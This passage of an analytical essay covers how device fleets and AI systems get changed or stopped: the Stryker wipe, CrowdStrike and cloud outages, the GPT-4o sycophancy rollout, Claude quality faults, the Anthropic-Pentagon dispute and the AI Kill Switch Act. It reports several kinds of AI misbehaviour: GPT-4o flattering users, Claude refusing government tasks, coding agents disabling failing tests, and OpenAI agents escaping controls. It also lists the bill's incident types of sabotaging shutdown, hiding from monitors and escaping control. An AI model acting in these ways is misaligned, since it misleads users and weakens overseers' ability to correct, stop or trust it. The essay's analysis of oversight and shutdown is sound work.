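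Stryker's products escaped the attack for a similar reason. Some of its hospital software ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds, apart from the company's office systems, and its Mako surgical robot had no network connection. The separation was incomplete, because one messaging product, Vocera Ease, relied on Microsoft's Entra ID to check its users' logins. Stryker says the attack did not affect that component, but an intruder might use a login service shared by the office and a product to get from one to the other. An AI developer might likewise keep its model servers apart from its office network but let staff log in to both with the same accounts.

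A company can also limit what a command does. Stryker's employees had enrolled personal phones to read work email, and some lost their own data in the wipe. Deleting only the work data would have been enough to protect the company's information. A contributor to Microsoft Tech Community recommends setting up personal phones so that a wipe reaches only that data. Permissions for AI systems can be limited in the same way. An operator who adjusts a usage limit does not need permission to replace the weights, and someone who halts a model in an emergency does not need permission to delete it.

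The third kind of limit is a cap on speed. If a fleet accepts at most *r* destructive commands an hour, and staff need *t* hours to notice an attack and block the account, the attacker can damage at most *r* × *t* machines. With a cap of 500 an hour, an attack like the one on Stryker would have wiped about 1,500 devices in three hours, instead of nearly 80,000. Few companies lose or retire 500 devices in an hour, so the cap would rarely delay ordinary work. CISA's alert does not include such a cap.

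A cap on each order is of little use if an attacker can send a thousand orders, and a cap on each account fails if the attacker can create more accounts, as happened at Stryker, so the count has to cover the whole fleet. The administrators it restrains must also be unable to change the cap, or an intruder with their access will raise it first. Because a cap only slows the damage, somebody also has to be watching. If the change made to Grok's prompt at 3:15 in the morning had rolled out slowly, it might have reached only a few users before anyone at xAI was awake to look at it, but it would have kept spreading until somebody did.

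Caps are harder to justify for stop commands. If an AI system is causing serious harm, its operator may need to halt every copy within minutes, and a limit of 500 an hour would be too slow. A reasonable compromise is to base the limit on how hard the command is to undo. Pausing a chatbot leaves its weights in place, and the operator can restart it if the alarm proves false, so one command could reasonably reach every copy. Deleting or overwriting the weights on customers' machines could take weeks to repair and is rarely as urgent, so those commands should go out gradually. This compromise works less well for vehicles, because a sudden halt can leave them in a dangerous place.

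### Losing the means of recovery

Stryker and Viasat both lost some of the tools they needed for repairs. Stryker's chief executive wrote that staff and outside experts had to "regain access" to the company's systems before removing the intruders. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* collected unconfirmed posts by employees saying that some people could not log in because the codes they needed were on phones the attackers had wiped. On Viasat's KA-SAT network, any remote repair had to go through the damaged modems themselves.

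An insider can cause the same problem on purpose. In 2023 an engineer at the industrial gas company Messer North America locked its administrators out of the network, and the company received a demand for $750,000. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that the engineer was sentenced to 32 months in prison. Grok was much easier to repair because xAI kept control of its servers and only had to restore a piece of text.

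For an AI developer, the worst version of the Stryker attack might be one that wiped the laptops and phones of the engineers who run a model. The model could go on answering millions of people while nobody at the company could log in to change or stop it. A few emergency accounts would reduce this risk, provided that their login keys are on hardware the office management system can't wipe and that staff regularly practise using the accounts. Because these accounts could also be misused, the company has to store the keys securely and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses one. It also needs to keep copies of the model's weights and settings in storage that everyday administrators can't erase.

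## How do fleets get changed or stopped by accident?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, roughly a hundred times as many as attackers later wiped at Stryker. Authorised staff had sent a genuine file through the normal channel, and the computers accepted it as they should have. Google and Cloudflare caused large outages in much the same way in 2025. All three companies released their program code in stages, but sent small files of data or settings almost everywhere at once.

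### CrowdStrike

Businesses install CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor on their computers to detect attacks. New versions of the sensor go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The sensor also receives small files of detection rules, which let it recognise a new attack technique without a new version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

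In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but its sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Four releases in March and April worked normally because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the automated tests also used wildcards there and so missed the mismatch. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor read past the end of its list, and because it was running in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

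A validation program had checked the new rule, but it too assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on that check and on the earlier successes, and didn't test the new rule in the sensor. Loading the file on a single test computer would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the company protects these files against tampering, but those protections didn't help because nobody had tampered with this one.

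CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them ran critical services. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

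CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little more than an hour, and computers that connected after that were unaffected. Those that had already crashed often could not stay online long enough to fetch the corrected file, like the KA-SAT modems that could not rejoin their network. Some recovered after a restart, preferably on a wired connection. Others needed repair by hand, sometimes with a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

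### Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Google Cloud rents out computing and AI services. A program called Service Control checks each request against policies, such as the customer's usage quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a reprint of Google's full incident report by its customer Ventrata, traces the outage to a new quota check that engineers added on 29 May 2025. They released it region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

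On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had built an off switch for this check and had activated it everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered within two hours of the first failures, but in one of the larger regions the restarting programs overloaded the database they all needed to read, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

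Google (2025) lists dozens of affected products, including Gmail and the service companies use to access its Gemini models. Google has not said how many customers the outage affected. For some of them, a bad quota record had the same effect as a command to stop an AI model, even though nothing was wrong with the model.

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its input features, the traits it bases the estimate on. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new bots.

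At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file, and the database then returned duplicate entries. The program that reads the file normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The new file contained more than 200, so the program crashed. Cloudflare (2025) describes the file as having doubled in size, although an increase from about 60 features to more than 200 is more than a doubling.

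Customers' websites began returning errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were changing the database gradually, so each new file could come from an altered or unaltered part of it, and the network kept failing and recovering. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down too. Although the engineers had staged the database change, the file it corrupted still went everywhere at once.

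Cloudflare stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had restored an older one by 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, and all services were working normally by 17:06. Cloudflare doesn't say how many websites were affected, but calls this its worst outage since 2019.

Some customers, on an older version of Cloudflare's software, saw no errors, but the system gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away many real people.

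CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had good reason to send these files quickly, because attackers keep changing their methods. An AI developer faces similar pressure when it adjusts a filter to block a new kind of misuse. But it takes only minutes to load the file into the real program before sending it out, or to try it on a few machines. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends that configuration changes go through the same defined phases as code.

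The receiving program can also handle a bad file more safely. Google plans to let requests through when a quota check fails. That is sensible for quotas but riskier for an AI system's safety filter, because users would receive unfiltered answers. A filter that rejects a faulty file and keeps using the last working one would avoid both an outage and unfiltered answers.

### Updates that made models worse

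OpenAI began sending a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, to users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered users, and it could also reinforce their doubts, stoke their anger or encourage them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update extensively, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

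The user trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it also used such ratings to judge trials. People often prefer agreeable answers, which could push a model towards flattery and then make the flattery look like an improvement.

By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

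Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025 for a different reason. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline entirely to faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected only 0.8% of requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributes work among its servers caused more requests to be misdirected. The proportion peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

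A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from an attempted repair. Claude's software had sometimes discarded the most likely next word, so engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but removing it exposed a deeper fault that could have the same effect. Anthropic reversed the changes that led to the second and third faults between 2 and 12 September, and finished correcting the first on its own platforms by 16 September.

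Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the assistant reasoned by default, to make it faster. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every later step, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, which made the assistant worse at coding.

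According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faulty March change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The length limit had also gone through weeks of testing, but Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which revealed it. The company removed the limit on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) partly blames differences between what staff and customers were using. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version it releases to the public.

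### Why a worse model is harder to notice

A monitoring program can count the errors from a crashed server, but a worse model usually still produces fluent answers, so someone has to judge whether they are good.

| Incident | What users saw | Time until the operator recognised a problem | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Failed requests | 2 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Error pages | 3 minutes | 3 hours for most traffic |
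| GPT-4o, 2025 | Flattery | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Some worse answers | About 3 weeks | 6 weeks on Anthropic's own platforms |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, 2026 | Forgetfulness | Over a week to confirm the cause | 15 days |

Faulty updates are hard to detect partly because a model's test scores vary by chance. Suppose a model solves 80% of test tasks and a faulty update reduces this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, an operator would need to test each version on a separate set of about 2,900 tasks. If the fault instead ruins only 0.8% of requests, the average falls from 80% to about 79.4%, and each version would need roughly 60,000 tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, but small faults still require large tests.

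Anthropic had other difficulties finding the faults in 2025. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still pass a test. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

When the weights have not changed, engineers can run the same prompts through the old and new software and compare the probabilities assigned to each possible next word, which should be nearly identical. This test is more sensitive than checking answer quality. It has to cover the conditions of real use, because one of the 2025 faults appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also added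 a check for unexpected characters, which would catch the stray Thai text but not a subtly worse answer.

### A false emergency order

An emergency command can also be a mistake. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency sent people across the state a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, adding "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The *Preliminary Report* (2018) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, gives the time of the alert as 8:07 a.m.

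The FCC's investigators found that the officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert had mistaken a drill for a real attack, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Early accounts attributed the alert to the menu's design. According to ITPro's *How a poor user interface design caused the Hawaii missile scare*, which cites The Washington Post, the menu listed "test missile alert" next to "missile alert". An employee supposedly picked the wrong one and then clicked through the only safeguard, a single confirmation prompt.

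A confirmation prompt such as "Are you sure?" may catch an accidental click, but an officer who believes that a missile is coming will answer yes. A second person might have known about the drill, but before that morning the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the FCC findings quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2018). The most useful check would have been a call to the US Pacific Command, which is responsible for telling the state about real missiles and quickly established that this threat was false.

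The software was still partly to blame. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* summarises Hawaii's own investigation, which criticised the software's design and poor management controls. In its *Report on Standard Operating Procedures for Emergency Alerting*, the FCC advisory council CSRIC later recommended keeping test and live alerts in separate environments. The operator of an AI fleet could likewise rehearse a shutdown on a system that cannot reach real users. That would not prove that a real order gets through, so the operator would also have to stop a small part of the live fleet from time to time.

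According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency quickly realised its alert was false, but took 13 minutes to announce this on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. An operator that can stop a fleet with one command should therefore prepare a resume order in advance and decide who may send it.

### Staged rollout

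In a staged rollout, an operator sends a change to a small part of the fleet, watches what happens and widens the release only if the results look normal. Suppose a company updates a fleet of 1,000,000 systems on this schedule:

| Time since release | Share of fleet | Systems with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1% | 10,000 |
| Next four hours | 10% | 100,000 |
| After five hours | 100% | 1,000,000 |

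If staff notice a fault and halt the release after 30 minutes, the release has reached 10,000 systems instead of a million. After three hours, it would have reached 100,000.

On the same schedule, CrowdStrike's file would have reached 85,000 computers in the first hour, taking the 8.5 million affected computers as the whole fleet. The company took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, and by then the second stage would have raised the number to 850,000. An automatic check before each stage would have prevented that increase by detecting the missing reports, since computers that crash stop reporting to the company. CISA and its partners recommend a similar safeguard, an automatic breaker or emergency stop for the rollout itself.

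The stages have to last long enough for a fault to appear. The 2026 Claude Code bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a one-hour first stage would have ended before anyone could trigger it. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and this schedule would have finished long before then.

Small stages also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one system in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 10,000 systems will have it. In a fleet of a million, it would affect about ten systems. That might be tolerable for a chatbot, but not if the fault makes a vehicle's brakes fail. Choosing a varied group for the first stage helps, because volunteers with new hardware and fast connections may never encounter the conditions that cause trouble elsewhere. Even a varied group can't reveal a fault that nothing triggers during the rollout.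 Google's new quota check reached every region with its fault undetected for this reason.

On this schedule, an urgent stop command would take five hours to reach the last 900,000 systems, so urgent stops need separate rules. But a command that skips the stages will also reach the whole fleet if someone sends it by mistake.

### Rollback

Once staff have halted a faulty release, the quickest repair is often to restore the previous version. They can do this before they fully understand the fault, as long as they know which change caused it and have kept a working copy of the earlier version. For a large model, this means keeping the old weights close to the servers, because copying hundreds of gigabytes to thousands of machines takes time. Changing settings can limit the damage during the rollback, as OpenAI did with a new system prompt for GPT-4o.

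A device that rejects old updates to prevent replay attacks will also reject a legitimate rollback. The operator can solve this by reissuing the old contents as a new update, with a higher sequence number and a fresh signature. CrowdStrike's repair worked similarly, because the restored file had a later timestamp than the faulty one and the sensor used the later file.

Restoring a whole fleet at once can cause a second failure. At Google, the restarting programs overloaded a database, and the company now plans to make programs wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts slowed the customer control panel for almost an hour after the main repair. OpenAI took about a day to complete its rollback, partly to keep the service stable.

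The outage may also disable the tools people need to fix it. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Google posted its first public notice about an hour late because its status page was down too. Some customers received no warning because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

A central rollback does not help a machine that can no longer connect. CISA and its partners advise operators to plan separately for cases where automatic rollback is impossible. One solution, from Moran, is to keep a second valid version on the device. If the Falcon sensor had gone back to its previous rules after, say, two crashes in a row, most of the 8.5 million computers could probably have recovered without manual repair.

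## Who may order a change or a stop?

A running system can check which key or account sent a command, but not whether the sender had the right to send it, since that depends on contracts, company rules and law. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic clashed twice over who controls access to Claude, and legislators began writing rules for government orders to stop AI systems. Rules about who may give orders matter for security in much the same way as a device's list of trusted signers. Without them, staff who receive an order have to decide during an emergency whether to obey it.

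### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it cut off every customer. The controls ended on 30 June.

The order was genuine and Anthropic obeyed it, but American customers also lost access to the models. Blocking foreign network addresses would not have solved the problem, because many foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans live abroad.

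A company can stop service to a particular group only if it can identify the group's members. An Intune administrator can wipe the Irish laptops alone because someone labelled them beforehand. Anthropic had no such label for its users' nationality. It could create one by checking every user's passport, but it would then hold identity records that thieves would want. Business customers could instead vouch for their own staff, which would at least let a hospital or a bank stay connected while the company dealt with everyone else.

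The department had legal power over Anthropic, which could switch the models off, so it did not need access to the company's servers. A government could already bring about a very broad stop without the AI Kill Switch Act, which had not yet been introduced. The introduced text is dated 13 July.

### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

The other dispute concerned copies of Claude that Anthropic does not run. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

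On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

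Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, which, if he was right, meant the department had installed a system that Anthropic could stop.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then neither side disputed how changes reach Claude Gov. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department test the model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives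 each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

This description is Anthropic's own account, given by two senior employees. The government had strong reason to challenge it but offered no evidence against it. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

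The arrangement protects the department from interference, but it also creates a safety risk. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the department and offer a replacement, but only the department and its contractors could stop the copies already running.

The bans on the two uses were also less of an obstacle than the public argument suggested. For Claude Gov, they were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the department did with the model, so it could complain about a breach or go to court but could not prevent one.

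### Trust in the next version

The government's remaining argument concerned replacement models. Anthropic trains every new Claude, and the department feared that the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to suit its own moral and political views. Requiring a valid signature would not prevent this, because Anthropic would be the legitimate signer, as the attacker was at XZ Utils.

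This concern is worth taking seriously because nobody can read a model's intentions from its billions of parameters, and tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The department also had some experience of Claude refusing official work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But even an unintended refusal in the middle of an operation could do as much harm as a remote shutdown.

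Michael gave two more reasons for distrust. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The first complaint is more serious, because a commander who has to call a supplier for permission depends on someone answering, even if the supplier cannot switch the system off.

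But the argument about replacements applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, and Lin noted that many companies could slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it refused the contract terms and publicly explained why. The department was auditing the Anthropic software it already had, and did not tell the court that it had found any tampering. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, so it is hard to believe that he expected sabotage from the company.

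The department also decides when to install a new version. If it distrusts one, it can keep the old model while it runs more tests, or switch suppliers. Keeping the old model is only a temporary remedy, because the department goes without the fixes in newer versions. Switching suppliers is the more complete remedy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the law that Hegseth had relied on. That law requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. The government's records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The department's own rules called for a risk assessment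 from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. Having a separate official assess the risk is a useful safeguard, because a negotiator may start to treat a supplier's stubbornness as a sign of danger.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in a parallel case, disagreed with the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to tell the contractors that they could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The government's own lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for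 that part of his order.

### Two courts and two laws

The department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case and its filings.

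On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

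| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the government |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
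| View of Anthropic's public refusal | A protected opinion that the government punished | Rejection of a necessary contract term |

The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference. Lin read the first as a law against covert acts by hostile parties, and an openly stated contract position does not resemble such an act. The second covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also seem to have disagreed about how much the department must prove before it can act on distrust.

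At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Both points apply to every large language model now on sale. If opacity and a lack of trust are enough, the department could probably exclude any AI company it falls out with. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

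On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In California, the government had appealed against an earlier, temporary order from Lin, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

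### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with support from both parties. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their own models and would let the government order them to do so. The Pentagon had earlier worried that an AI company could stop its own model.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system's development must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The bill could cover both the original developer and a cloud provider such as Amazon, which controls the copies it hosts. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside it.

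Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, each company must be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would set the details in rules. It would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving an essential service to a backup or an earlier version. These steps would keep a hospital, for example, from losing its AI system without a substitute. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

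The Secretary of Homeland Security has the power to order a stop, either directly or through CISA. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could stop a model that millions of people use even if both objected.

The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and incidents during structured tests do not count:

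- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from those monitoring it
- the system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last kind is very broad. A coding agent that disables a failing test to finish its task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and current models do such things fairly often. Keeping orders reasonable would therefore depend mostly on the requirement that they be proportionate to the incident. But the power applies only after an incident has happened, so the secretary could not order a stop merely because a disaster seemed likely the next day. The escape category might cover some of those cases, since a model can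 escape control before it does any damage.

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the weights and the records of what the system did, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks, by inspection if necessary. Preserving the weights is sensible because it keeps the stop reversible and gives investigators something to examine.

Most violations of the bill could cost up to $2 million a day, but violations of its emergency part could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of penalties would equal a year's revenue from the system for a company that earns only the minimum $500 million.

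A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to reply. If the secretary doesn't reply, the request is denied. The order stays in force throughout, so a company that used all of its 48 hours might wait a week under the order for a first answer. The company can also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and, apart from these appeals, no procedure for lifting them. A revised bill could make orders expire after a few days unless the secretary justifies renewing them.

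The bill also raises problems for cases like the Pentagon's because it has no exemption for models on military systems. If its rules covered Claude Gov, Anthropic might need the remote access that Michael had warned about and that Lin found it did not have. If the rules instead placed the duty on the contractor that runs the model, Homeland Security could order the contractor to stop a system in the middle of a military operation without having to consult the Defense Secretary. Homeland Security must consider how companies make their weights available when it decides whom the rules cover, so it could address this conflict then, but the bill doesn't require it to.

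### Objections and other governments

In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill outright. They argue that a rogue system seizing air traffic control and locking out its operators is science fiction and a poor basis for policy. That judgement looks too quick after the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into another company's systems. The warning in their title is harder to dismiss, because many services would depend on any model large enough to fall under the bill, and stopping it could itself cause an emergency.

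In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who decides, what would be stopped, and when a stop is justified. Lieu's bill names a decision-maker but is much vaguer about what would be stopped. "Shut down such technology" could mean a single faulty version, every version of the model, or the hardware it runs on, and these would affect very different numbers of people.

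A legal power to order a stop may also be slow to enforce if a company refuses. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether American officials could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Realistically, officials would probably have to take an uncooperative company to court, although Axios quotes President Trump as saying that "we always have something to stop them". Even if they won, they would have to find the right building, and backup generators might keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry the decision out.

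Other American proposals are at an earlier stage. The Senate has its own bill, S. 5417, and California's executive order N-9-26 set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations.

The British government has taken the opposite position, rejecting calls for a kill switch in September 2026, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title quotes an argument that Britain should not act alone because systems created in the United States would overwhelm it anyway. A British order could not shut down a model in a Virginia data centre, but Britain could still order a company to stop serving British users or to halt machines on British soil. Those powers would help in a smaller incident even if they could not prevent a global one.

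### Checking that an order is real

Lieu's bill, as introduced, would require large companies to build a way to stop some of the world's most widely used software, and would penalise them if it failed when the government ordered its use. The bill would not require them to protect this capability from unauthorised use, so a company could comply with a switch that any of several hundred employees could press. The bill counts interference with a lawful stop as an incident but doesn't mention forged stop orders. It also doesn't specify how the secretary would send an order to a company, or how the company would recognise it.

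That omission matters because a convincing forged order would carry the threat of a $20 million daily fine. Someone pretending to be a CISA official could frighten an employee with proper access into sending the stop command, without having to break into the company.

A phone call to confirm the order would prevent most such mistakes, as it could have in Hawaii. A company could agree in advance with CISA on which officials may send an order and what number to call them back on, and then ignore any number that came with the order. The bill sets no deadline in minutes for carrying out an order, and it allows fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so a ten-minute check should be safe. It would be better to write the check into the law, because sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown is itself a covered incident, and a cautious lawyer might advise against any delay.

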